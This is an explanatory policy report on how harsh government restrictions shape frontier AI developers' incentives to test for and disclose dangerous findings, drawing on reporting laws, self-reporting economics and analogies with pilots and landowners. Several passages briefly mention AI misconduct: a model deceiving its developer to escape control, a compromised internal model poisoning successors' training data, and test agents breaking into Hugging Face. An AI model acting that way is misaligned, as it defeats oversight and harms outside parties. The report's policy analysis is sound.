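# How Severe Should Restrictions Be When AI Developers Report Dangerous Findings?

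## Why the severity of a restriction affects what developers report

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and they run many of the tests before anyone outside the company has used the model. Several governments now require developers to report some of what they learn. A government that receives a report may then restrict what the developer can do with the model. Deciding how severe the restriction should be is hard because the company that would face it also decides whether to report.

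Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and only people inside the company know. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, noting that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed a significant leap in the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model before releasing it. Another company with the same result would lose little by reporting it if it expected only some extra monitoring. If it expected an order to stop using the model, it would have a commercial reason to keep the result to itself and to avoid running the next test.

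### Findings and who can see them

A finding is evidence a developer holds that its model has a dangerous capability, or has caused or nearly caused a safety incident. Disclosure, or reporting, means telling a government body, other developers or the public about it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for a reporting system. It covers safety test results, actual harms, near misses and signs of abilities such as deception or weapons development. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive this material, but only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of training. Developers would receive other companies' safety information only if they contributed their own, which gives them something in return for reporting.

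Customers, academics and security firms can learn a good deal about a model that is on sale by probing it, but outsiders cannot probe a model that runs only inside the company. Public records of AI failures do not fill this gap. Kolt and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

Models used only internally matter more as developers give them more work. Charnock and colleagues describe models that write code for AI research, generate training data and help evaluate other models, and they warn that a misaligned or compromised one could poison its successors' training data. In the legal analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the models that developers use internally to be more capable, in most cases, than the ones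 the public can buy. Developers may also run them with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of a model's capabilities. Internal use can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Developers invite some outsiders to examine their systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But where access depends on the developer's consent, a developer that fears what an outsider might find can refuse access.

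### From added safeguards to a halt

A triggered restriction is a limit that an authority imposes, in response to a finding, on developing, using or releasing a model. The mildest kind is added safeguards, which leave the model in use but add extra security, monitoring or filtering. Staged access is more severe and allows the developer to release the model only to vetted users for a set time. The most severe is a halt, an order to stop developing, using or releasing the model. A notice-and-cure period can soften any of these restrictions by giving the developer time to fix a problem before the restriction takes effect. A response schedule is a list, fixed in advance, of which finding leads to which restriction.

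These measures burden developers to very different degrees. Extra filtering takes engineers' time and irritates some legitimate users. Staged access postpones revenue. A halt stops revenue from the model and gives competitors time to catch up. If the halt extends to internal use, the developer also loses a research tool. That loss could be large, because Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used a preview version of Mythos (cited by Charnock and colleagues).

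### What reporting laws require now

The United States has no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers. In a September 2026 Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Congress was then considering bills that would change this.

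*California SB 53* (2025) was the first of three state laws. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow it closely, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet those duties.

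| Law or code | Deadline for an incident report | What starts the clock | Reporting on internal use | Automatic restriction after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | As in California | None |
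| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | As in California | None |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness of the model's involvement | Description in a report due before market release | None from the regulator; the developer must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also share a narrow definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena observe that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

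The software-exploiting model in the example above fits none of the four, so its developer would not have to send California an incident report. If the company had annual revenue above $500 million and had assessed the risk from using the model internally, it would have to send a summary of that assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public would see a summary of risk assessments only when the company released the model, which might happen months later or never.

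New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity, and in March 2026 she signed amendments aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate text still forbids large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and a dangerous test result does not affect it.

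A report can have consequences even when no restriction is automatic. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require risk mitigation and to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission presents technical dialogue with the company as the first tool and these powers as a fallback, so a developer cannot know in advance which response a report will bring.

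The American laws can also lead to restrictions in a less obvious way. Each requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and California and New York can fine a company that breaks its own. If a company has promised to hold back any model above a certain threshold, a finding that a model exceeds it can therefore trigger a restriction. Governments can also restrict models under laws unrelated to reporting. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The restriction a developer expects shapes its decision about what to report, whether or not a reporting law mentions that restriction.

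### Three ways to avoid a restriction

A developer that expects a severe restriction can avoid it by not testing, by not concluding that a result crossed a threshold, or by not telling anyone about the result.

Not testing is the hardest of these to detect from outside. Arnold and Llerena explain that if a duty to report begins only with a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or run them less rigorously. California's rule on internal use partly shares this weakness, since it requires a summary of "any assessment" and a company that has made none has nothing to summarize. The company must follow its published framework, which sets some minimum for its testing, but it writes that framework itself.

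Weak testing has much the same effect as no testing. A model's score depends on how hard the testers work to draw out its abilities, with better instructions, more tools and repeated attempts. A team that stops early will record a lower score, and that score will be accurate for the tests it ran. The European Commission code addresses this more directly than the state laws do, by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations before a model goes on the market and a safety margin for abilities the tests failed to bring out. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such state requirement according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could notice that a company had not run the tests it committed to in its framework, but a company that committed to little would pass.

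A developer can also avoid reporting a dangerous finding without lying, by never concluding that it has one. Test results are often ambiguous, and California leaves developers to define the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that fears the consequences of crossing a threshold can order more tests or decide that the test conditions were unrealistic, and either step may be defensible. The definition of an incident is also open to interpretation, because it depends on contested ideas such as deception and materially increased risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot settle these points without the information that a report is supposed to produce. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by counting the deadline from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot postpone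 it just by withholding a formal verdict. However, that rule applies to incidents and does not cover capability thresholds, which the company sets and interprets itself.

Not reporting a dangerous finding is outright concealment, and it is illegal where a law requires the report. It is also the riskiest course for the company, because the finding exists in documents and in people's memories. The detection chance is the probability that a hidden finding becomes known. California raises this chance by forbidding retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and by requiring large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

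The fines look small compared with the cost of a halt. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York can fine up to $3 million for later violations, and so can Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European maximum is much higher, at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

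Larger fines for concealment would not solve the whole problem and might make part of it worse. A company that never runs a test has no finding to conceal, so larger fines make not testing relatively more attractive unless the law also requires testing. Not testing is arguably worse for safety than concealment, because a developer that conceals a finding can still quietly repair the model, while one that never tested will not know there is anything to repair.

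Restrictions are only one factor in a developer's decision to report. Disclosure can reveal research strategy to competitors, and Charnock and colleagues concede that even a confidential report may lead a regulator to find a company's practices concerning. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. But openness can earn trust, and some executives would report a grave danger regardless of the consequences for them. The severity of a restriction therefore does not always determine whether a company reports. The argument concerns cases where the expected restriction could change the decision. There is little direct evidence of how often that happens among AI developers, since the laws are new and attach so few restrictions to reports.

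### Disclosure and protection

A scheme for responding to findings has two aims, disclosure and protection. Disclosure informs people who can act on a danger, and protection reduces the harm the model does. Each is worth little without the other. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports go to an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but loses most of the benefit. And a restriction that depends on a report cannot address a finding that goes unreported.

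The protection a response schedule provides is roughly the share of dangers that become known multiplied by the risk it removes from each. A more severe restriction removes more risk from each known danger but may reduce the share that become known. The balance can differ between dangers. A halt would remove little extra risk if filtering can already contain most of a modest weakness, and it could discourage many future reports. But if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, it may be indefensible to leave it in use to encourage the next developer to come forward.

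If the government sets the schedule of restrictions in advance, developers have less to guess about, which should encourage reporting by those who fear harsher restrictions than the government intends. But they also learn exactly which finding would bring a halt, and therefore which test to avoid. Whether one schedule can both encourage reporting and restrict dangerous work depends on the reporting condition, which holds when a developer is better off reporting a finding than hiding it. This condition is hardest to meet for the most dangerous findings, where the case for a halt is strongest.

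## Working out when a developer gains by reporting

Comparing two costs gives a first prediction of which findings a developer will report. The comparison applies to a developer that already holds a finding, knows which restriction a report would bring, and decides purely on cost. It uses three quantities:

- C is what the restriction would cost the developer.
- p is the detection chance for a finding the developer hides.
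- F is the penalty for concealment. It includes fines and any other loss the company suffers because it hid the finding, such as a cancelled government contract.

A developer that reports pays C for certain. A developer that hides the finding pays nothing if nobody finds out. If the finding does become known, the authority imposes the restriction anyway and punishes the concealment, so the developer pays C + F. On average, hiding costs p(C + F), and the developer does at least as well by reporting when

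C ≤ p(C + F).

Subtracting pC from both sides gives C(1 − p) ≤ pF, and dividing by 1 − p puts the reporting condition in a more useful form:

C ≤ pF / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the reporting limit, the highest restriction cost at which a developer would still report. It equals the concealment penalty multiplied by the odds of detection. With a detection chance of 50 percent, the limit equals the penalty, and with a chance of 10 percent, it falls to a ninth of the penalty. The formula does not include the danger the model poses, so a more serious finding makes a report more likely only if it raises p or F, and it will usually raise C as well.

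### An example with three restrictions

In this invented example, a developer that conceals a finding has a 30 percent chance of being detected and would then face a $400 million penalty. Added safeguards would cost the developer $20 million, staged access $150 million and a halt $900 million. The reporting limit is 0.3 × $400 million / 0.7, or about $171 million.

| Restriction | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice | Penalty at which reporting pays | Detection chance at which reporting pays |
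|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | 20 | 126 | Report | 47 | 5% |
| Staged access | 150 | 165 | Report | 350 | 27% |
| Halt | 900 | 390 | Hide | 2,100 | 69% |

The developer gains by reporting every finding except one that would lead to a halt, which it saves 510 by hiding. It gains only 15 by reporting a finding that would lead to staged access, so a slightly less worried developer would hide that finding too.

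The last two columns each change only one figure. A penalty of 2,100 far exceeds what current laws allow for most companies. Europe's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would reach $400 million for a company with turnover of about $13 billion, and $2.1 billion only for one with $70 billion. Reputational losses could make up some of the difference, but an authority cannot set them.

Raising the detection chance to 69 percent may be more realistic for findings that many people know about. If ten employees know of a finding and each has an independent 3.5 percent chance of telling the authority, the chance that at least one does so is 30 percent. With about 33 employees, it is 69 percent. Real employees' decisions are not independent, since they talk to each other and share managers. Because detection becomes more likely as more people know, a company that fears a halt also has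 a reason to keep dangerous results within a small team.

An authority could instead lower C, for instance by paying a developer part of what a halt costs it.

### Adding protection to the comparison

Suppose the model in the example would cause expected harm of 5,000 without restrictions. Added safeguards cut that harm by 50 percent, staged access by 80 percent and a halt by 98 percent. A halt would protect people best if developers reported every finding. But a developer that expects a halt hides the finding, and the authority finds out in only 30 percent of cases, so the halt averts 0.3 × 98 percent, or 29.4 percent, of the expected harm.

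Staged access averts the full 80 percent, because developers report the findings that lead to it. In money terms, staged access averts harm worth 4,000, added safeguards 2,500 and the halt 1,470. The halt removes the most danger from a known model, but it protects people least once developers respond to it.

The size of the expected harm does not affect this ranking, because it multiplies all three figures equally. It does affect how much effort an authority should put into getting the worst findings reported. A halt that every developer reported would avert 900 more than staged access and cost the developer 750 more. If the expected harm were ten times as large, the halt would avert 9,000 more for the same extra 750. It would then be well worth paying for inspectors, or for other measures that would make developers report findings that lead to a halt.

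### A discount for reporting

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the reporting condition for fines in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, a person who has done something harmful can either confess and pay a sanction r, or stay silent and face a probability p of paying a larger sanction s. The person confesses if r ≤ ps. In this report's notation, r is C and s is C + F.

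Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that an authority can offer a discount for confessing without encouraging more harmful acts. If it sets r equal to ps, offenders pay the same on average whether or not they confess, so the act is no more attractive than before. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who confess. People who dislike risk also gain, since they swap an uncertain penalty for a fixed one. Arun Malik independently analyzed self-reporting in a 1993 article on pollution, the only other analysis Kaplow and Shavell knew of in the law enforcement literature.

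The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. It must be at least s(1 − p), which in the example is 70 percent of the 1,300 that a halt and the concealment penalty cost together. A developer facing that combined loss would accept any restriction costing up to 390 in exchange for reporting. The simple condition assumes the same restriction for developers that report and those that hide, but an authority could impose staged access on a developer that reports and a halt on one that conceals the same finding. Reporting would then cost 150 and hiding an expected 390, leaving a margin of 240, which is much safer than 15. The authority could justify treating equally dangerous models differently if it cannot trust a company that concealed a danger to run staged access honestly.

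The result applies only partly to restrictions, because Kaplow and Shavell assume that fines cost society nothing to impose. An authority can therefore lower a fine without giving anything up, as long as deterrence holds. A restriction also contains the danger, so easing it for the developer usually leaves more of the danger in place. A halt also deprives legitimate users of the model. An authority can use the economics of self-reporting to work out how to get a finding reported, but not to decide how much protection is worth giving up for the report.

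Kaplow and Shavell also conclude that when harmful acts differ in gravity, an authority should focus its investigations on people who report having done nothing, followed by those who admit to minor acts. Those who confess to the gravest acts need no examination, since they have nothing worse to hide. This implies that inspectors of frontier developers should spend much of their time on companies that report little. Doing so also helps against a tactic that Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) warn about in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, where a firm discloses its lesser harms so that the regulator will look less closely for the serious ones. But exempting those who confess to the gravest acts fits AI badly, because Kaplow and Shavell's offender has usually finished the harmful act, while a dangerous model still exists after the report. The authority would have to keep checking that the restriction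 works.

### What an authority can infer from silence

An authority might hope to do without penalties by assuming the worst of any developer that stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows why this can work in a market. Suppose a seller offers closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low. Economists call this process unraveling, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

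In the same way, a developer with a mildly worrying test result would publish it to avoid suspicion of having an alarming one. Developers with somewhat worse results would follow, until only those with the worst results stayed silent.

Grossman's argument requires that anyone can check a statement at no cost and that buyers know the seller has the information. Neither holds reliably for tests of frontier models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or a weak test, and they often do not know whether a developer ran a particular test. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) builds on earlier work showing that when buyers do not know whether a seller has information, sellers with bad news can hide among sellers with no news. Suppose developers could have run a certain test on 100 models but ran it on only 60, then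 published 54 reassuring results and withheld six alarming ones. An authority would see no results for 46 models, 40 of which were never tested. Restricting all 46 would mostly punish companies that had hidden nothing.

A rule requiring every developer to run the test would restore the inference, because the six silent cases would then stand out. A regulator could also ask developers whether they ran the test and got an alarming result. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, observe that if a buyer may ask whether the seller investigated and got bad news, and the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure in effect becomes mandatory. A regulator's question would likewise force a developer with an alarming result to admit it or lie, and employees may be less willing to sign a false statement than to leave a report unwritten.

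Even where silence is informative, it hurts the developer only if someone acts on it. Grossman's silent seller loses money because buyers offer less. But a frontier developer's customers may not care much about a danger that mainly threatens other people, and an authority may lack the legal power to restrict a model on suspicion alone.

Dye studies sellers who must compensate buyers in proportion to how much the buyers overpaid. He finds that, over a wide range of conditions, raising the compensation rate makes sellers disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more profitable. A fixed fine paid to the government does not have this effect, so the result does not change the reporting condition. But it is a reason for caution about relying on customers' lawsuits to punish concealment.

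### The incentive not to test

The analysis so far covers developers that already have a dangerous finding. A developer can also avoid making one, and it has more reason to do so than the reporting condition suggests.

Pfaff and Sanchirico describe an environmental review that the Coors Brewing Company paid for at its brewery in Golden, Colorado. The review found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the violation without the review. Other firms could reasonably conclude that they should not look for violations of their own.

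Pfaff and Sanchirico identify two reasons why ordinary fines lead firms to investigate too little. First, an investigation leaves documents and witnesses, which raises the chance that the regulator will learn of any harm the firm finds and decides not to fix. Second, when the firm does fix a harm, it avoids a fine it would probably never have paid, because the regulator was unlikely to discover the harm without the firm's help. The firm therefore gains less from investigating than society does.

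In their numerical illustration, the chance of detection is 30 percent for a firm that has investigated and 15 percent for one that has not. The first figure matches the example here, and borrowing the second shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a developer thinks a test has a 10 percent chance of revealing the danger. If it skips the test and the model is in fact dangerous, it has a 15 percent chance of facing the restriction and faces no concealment penalty, since it concealed nothing. If it runs the test and finds the danger, it reports or hides the finding, whichever has the smaller expected loss.

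| Restriction | Average cost if the model is dangerous and the developer did not test | Cost if the developer tested and found the danger | Average loss from deciding to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | 3 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Staged access | 22.5 | 150 | 12.75 |
| Halt | 135 | 390 | 25.5 |

The last column is one tenth of the gap between the two before it. A developer will run the test only if its value to the company exceeds the cost of running it by at least that amount. Even added safeguards discourage testing slightly, though ordinary commercial reasons to understand a product would often outweigh the loss of 1.7. A loss of 25.5 could easily be enough to stop the developer from testing.

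Heavier penalties for concealment increase the average loss from testing. If the authority raised the penalty, F, to 2,100 to make developers report findings that lead to a halt, a developer that tested and found the danger would lose 900 instead of 390. The average loss from testing would triple, to 76.5.

A duty to disclose also discourages testing, because it takes away the option of testing and keeping quiet. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) finds that firms learn more about the risks of their products when they may stay silent about bad results. Given what firms already know, the public is better off with mandatory disclosure, but the extra knowledge gained under a voluntary rule can outweigh that benefit. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), an early source for this argument, treats testing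 as free, so a firm that declines to test can only be avoiding the result.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to a duty to disclose. He concludes that sellers who may stay silent have too much incentive to gather information, and that they should be required to disclose it. A seller who can hide a bad result may pay for a test in the hope that a good one will raise the price, even if nobody can use the information. Society loses little if a duty to disclose stops such tests. But Shavell considers an item's value to its buyer, which the price can reflect. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it, so the developer probably already tests too little.

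Shavell also assumes that the seller and the buyer start out equally informed. Bar-Gill and Porat drop that assumption and consider a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house. Under a duty to disclose, owners with the strongest suspicions may not hire a surveyor, so that buyers will assume their houses are average. Frontier developers are often in a similar position, because they see how a model performs on related tasks before they formally test it for dangerous abilities. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of a dangerous result at 50 percent instead of 10 stands to lose 127.5 on average by testing for a danger that would bring a halt, so developers have the most to lose from testing the models that most need it.

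Pfaff and Sanchirico propose correcting the incentive by fining firms more heavily for harms they never looked for. The extra penalty for skipping the test would need to be 850 under staged access and 5,100 under a halt to make skipping it as costly as finding and reporting the danger. These penalties are so high because the authority would discover the danger only 15 percent of the time.

Regulators often cannot observe how hard a firm looked for harm, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on indirect signs. One is how the regulator discovered the harm. If the regulator found it in the firm's own documents, the firm had probably investigated and should pay less than one whose violation was discovered some other way. Another sign is whether the firm would have fixed the harm if it had known. If a cheap filter would have contained a danger and the developer did not install one, it probably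 never looked for the danger. For AI, it may be simpler to require specific tests and check that developers run them, which would catch a skipped test before any harm occurs.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for uncovering a problem. That would bring C close to zero and remove most of the incentive not to test. But the authority would be unable to tell which model to restrict, so anonymous reporting suits research into trends better than responding to an urgent danger.

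### Where the prediction is fragile

The reporting condition leaves out a lot. The table below shows the reporting limit, originally 171, recalculated with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change to the example | New reporting limit | Would the developer report a finding that leads to staged access, at a cost of 150? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer believes the detection chance is 25 percent | 133 | No |
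| The authority can prove concealment in only two thirds of the cases it detects | 114 | No |
| By the time of detection, the restriction costs the developer only half as much | 141 | No |
| Reporting brings 20 in other costs that a developer avoids by hiding | 143 | No |
| The developer would give up 100 to avoid acting dishonestly | 314 | Yes |

With any of these changes, the developer still reports a finding that leads to added safeguards and still hides one that leads to a halt. The prediction is therefore fairly secure for the mildest and most severe restrictions, but the result for staged access depends on details that an authority is unlikely to know.

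A developer decides whether to report based on its own estimate of the chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people fail to confess because they underestimate the chance or size of the sanction, and others because they correctly see that detection is unlikely in their case. An authority that quietly improves its inspections will get no more reports until developers notice. An outsider might also discover what a model can do without being able to prove that the company already knew. The company would then face the restriction but not the penalty for not reporting.

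The other costs of reporting include the extra scrutiny that companies attract by volunteering information. A developer may also fear that the authority will start with a mild restriction and escalate to a halt. If so, the developer will include part of the cost of a halt in its estimate of C from the start.

A company that hides a finding for a year earns a year's revenue from the model, and a halt at the end of that year costs it less than an immediate one. Meanwhile, people may suffer harm that a report would have prevented. Kaplow and Shavell note that early warning of a toxic spill makes it easier to limit the damage. If half of the expected harm in the example happens before a hidden finding becomes known, the halt averts only 14.7 percent of the total expected harm, half the earlier figure.

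Expected harm can also encourage a developer to report if the developer has to pay for it. With expected harm of 5,000, a company liable for all of it would rather accept a halt costing 900 than keep running the model. Polinsky and Shavell find that when firms are strictly liable, paying for harm whether or not they were careless, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and victims would have to trace the harm to its model. Both limits are most likely to reduce what the company pays when the harm is catastrophic.

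The calculation of protection also assumed that a developer does nothing about a danger it hides, but a developer might quietly add safeguards. If every developer that hid a finding added safeguards that halved the expected harm, a policy of halts would avert 64.4 percent of the harm instead of 29.4 percent. That is much closer to the 80 percent from staged access, though still below it. How much weight to give this result depends on whether one trusts a company to choose and maintain good safeguards for a problem it is concealing.

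Finally, some developers would report from conscience or to protect their reputation. Pollution control gives some reason to doubt that financial incentives alone explain compliance. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences*, note that a surprisingly large share of firms comply with emission standards even though the expected penalties are low. But they explain this without appealing to conscience, by showing that lower fines can produce more compliance when firms must report their own emissions and the regulator can enforce the standards. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that firms act from conscience, though some may.

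For a single developer, conscience and reputation would have to be worth 510 to outweigh the gain from hiding a finding that leads to a halt. Across the industry, the effect of a halt policy depends on how many developers feel that strongly. If a share h of them would report such a finding whatever the consequences for themselves, and the authority detects 30 percent of the rest, the policy averts 98 percent × (0.3 + 0.7h) of the expected harm. It does better than added safeguards when h exceeds about 30 percent, and better than staged access when h exceeds about 74 percent. The halt is therefore preferable if nearly all frontier developers would report a grave danger regardless of the consequences, but staged access is preferable if only half would.

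## Checking the prediction against pilots, landowners and disease outbreaks

The reporting condition predicts that a developer will hide a finding when a restriction would harm it more than the risk of getting caught. Too few AI developers have faced a restriction after a report to test this directly, so the best evidence comes from people and governments in a similar position. Pilots may lose permission to fly if they disclose an illness. American landowners may lose the right to log their land if an endangered bird settles on it, and a country that reports an epidemic may lose trade and visitors.

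### Pilots who avoid medical care

American pilots need a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must disclose their medical conditions and medications to get one. A pilot with a normally disqualifying condition can apply for a Special Issuance, which the FAA grants case by case. Pilots usually cannot fly while they wait for the decision, so professionals may lose income.

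In 2022, William Hoffman and colleagues published a survey that asked US pilots whether they had ever avoided health care for fear of losing their flying status. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers with those from a similar Canadian survey. Of 3,765 American pilots, 56 percent said they had avoided care, as did 55 percent of 1,405 Canadians.

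According to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study*, 26.8 percent of these pilots had misrepresented or withheld information, and 7 percent had not reported a prescription medication. Others flew with a symptom that called for medical evaluation, which let them avoid a diagnosis they would have had to disclose. A developer can likewise avoid having a dangerous result to report by skipping the test.

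The 56 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for all pilots. Hoffman's team recruited partly through social media advertisements, and pilots with a grievance about the medical rules may have been more likely to respond. The team also counted a single skipped appointment in a long career as avoidance. The question itself mentioned fear of losing flying status, so the survey shows how pilots explain their own behavior. That is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who had no such status to lose.

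The one rough comparison of that kind comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which reports avoidance rates of 66 percent for civilians who are paid to fly and 44 percent for those who are not. This fits the prediction, since professionals who lose their certificate also lose their livelihood. But professionals also face medical examinations more often, which gives them more occasions to avoid one.

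*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety*, a study of fatal accidents in US general aviation (which excludes airlines) in 2015, attributes 5 percent of them to health problems the pilot had not reported. The researchers regard this as a minimum, because tests after death cannot always show that a medicine impaired the pilot.

The FAA has been reducing the consequences of disclosure for years. In 2010, it began letting pilots fly while taking any of four common antidepressants, and it promised not to take civil action against those who admitted within six months that they had concealed such treatment. Hoffman's survey still found widespread avoidance more than a decade later. No comparable survey exists from before 2010, so avoidance may have fallen in between, but the change did not end it.

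The FAA made more changes in 2026. *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (Ryan, 2026) describes a procedure the agency introduced on July 29 for pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions. The FAA still makes the first decision, but the pilot's own medical examiner can then renew the certificate. The examiner must send the case back to the FAA if new psychiatric symptoms appear or the condition gets worse. The FAA also stopped requiring a report from the chief pilot, a senior manager at the airline, in most antidepressant cases. This removed a drawback of disclosure that was unrelated to the decision on whether the pilot could fly.

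On September 25, the US Senate unanimously passed two bills on aviation mental health (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). One would speed up the FAA's medical approvals and increase funding for the office that handles them. The other would have the FAA publish a clear list of permitted medications and the duty limits that go with them. The list would work much like a response schedule, because pilots could look up the consequence of a prescription before deciding whether to accept it. In October, FAA officials discussed ways to reduce the backlog of medical reviews (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*).

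It is too early to know whether any of this has made pilots more open. The best available hint comes from an anonymous survey of 1,220 airline pilots, *Mental health of airline pilots in France*. Fear of losing their certificate made 28.3 percent unwilling to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms, while 54 percent said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career. That guarantee was hypothetical, and pilots may trust a real one less.

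Another figure that Ryan cites helps explain the emphasis on speed. The FAA says it ultimately refuses only about 0.1 percent of applicants who disclose a health issue. Pilots with the most serious conditions may be missing from that figure because they disclosed nothing. Even so, final refusals are so rare that they probably explain less of the avoidance than the wait for a decision or an exaggerated fear of refusal. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it suspended every reported model during a long review and then cleared nearly all of them. However lenient the final decisions were, developers would still weigh the months of suspension when deciding whether to report.

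### Landowners who cut trees early

The US Endangered Species Act prohibits killing a listed animal or, under the government's reading, damaging its habitat. The habitat rule applies to private land only when the species is present, so an owner of identical forest with no endangered animals may cut it down. The restriction therefore depends on a discovery, as a triggered restriction on an AI model does.

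The best-studied case is the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines in the American South. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, explain that it prefers trees more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Under guidelines issued in 1985, a landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, which could mean losing timber worth $30,000 to $200,000. An owner with woodpeckers nearby could legally avoid this risk by cutting the pines before they were old enough to attract the birds.

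Lueck and Michael tested whether owners did this, using government surveys of 1,199 privately owned pine plots in North Carolina. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984 and 1990, and owners logged 385 of them in between. The researchers counted the known woodpecker colonies around each plot and estimated how the chance of logging changed with that number, after allowing for the trees' age, value and species and the quality of the site.

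| Age of trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

A few nearby colonies made almost no difference to the chance of logging, but many colonies raised it by about six or seven percentage points. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly earlier. The average would drop by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner who became a well-known critic of the Act, made a similar change when he shortened his cycle from 80 years to 40.

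The result is moderately strong. It is statistically significant when the researchers count colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not when they count only those within 5, possibly because some of the closest plots were already under restrictions that prevented logging. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also finds that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to log and to clear-cut. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood estimate that events likely to raise owners' fears of habitat rules sped up land development by roughly a year.

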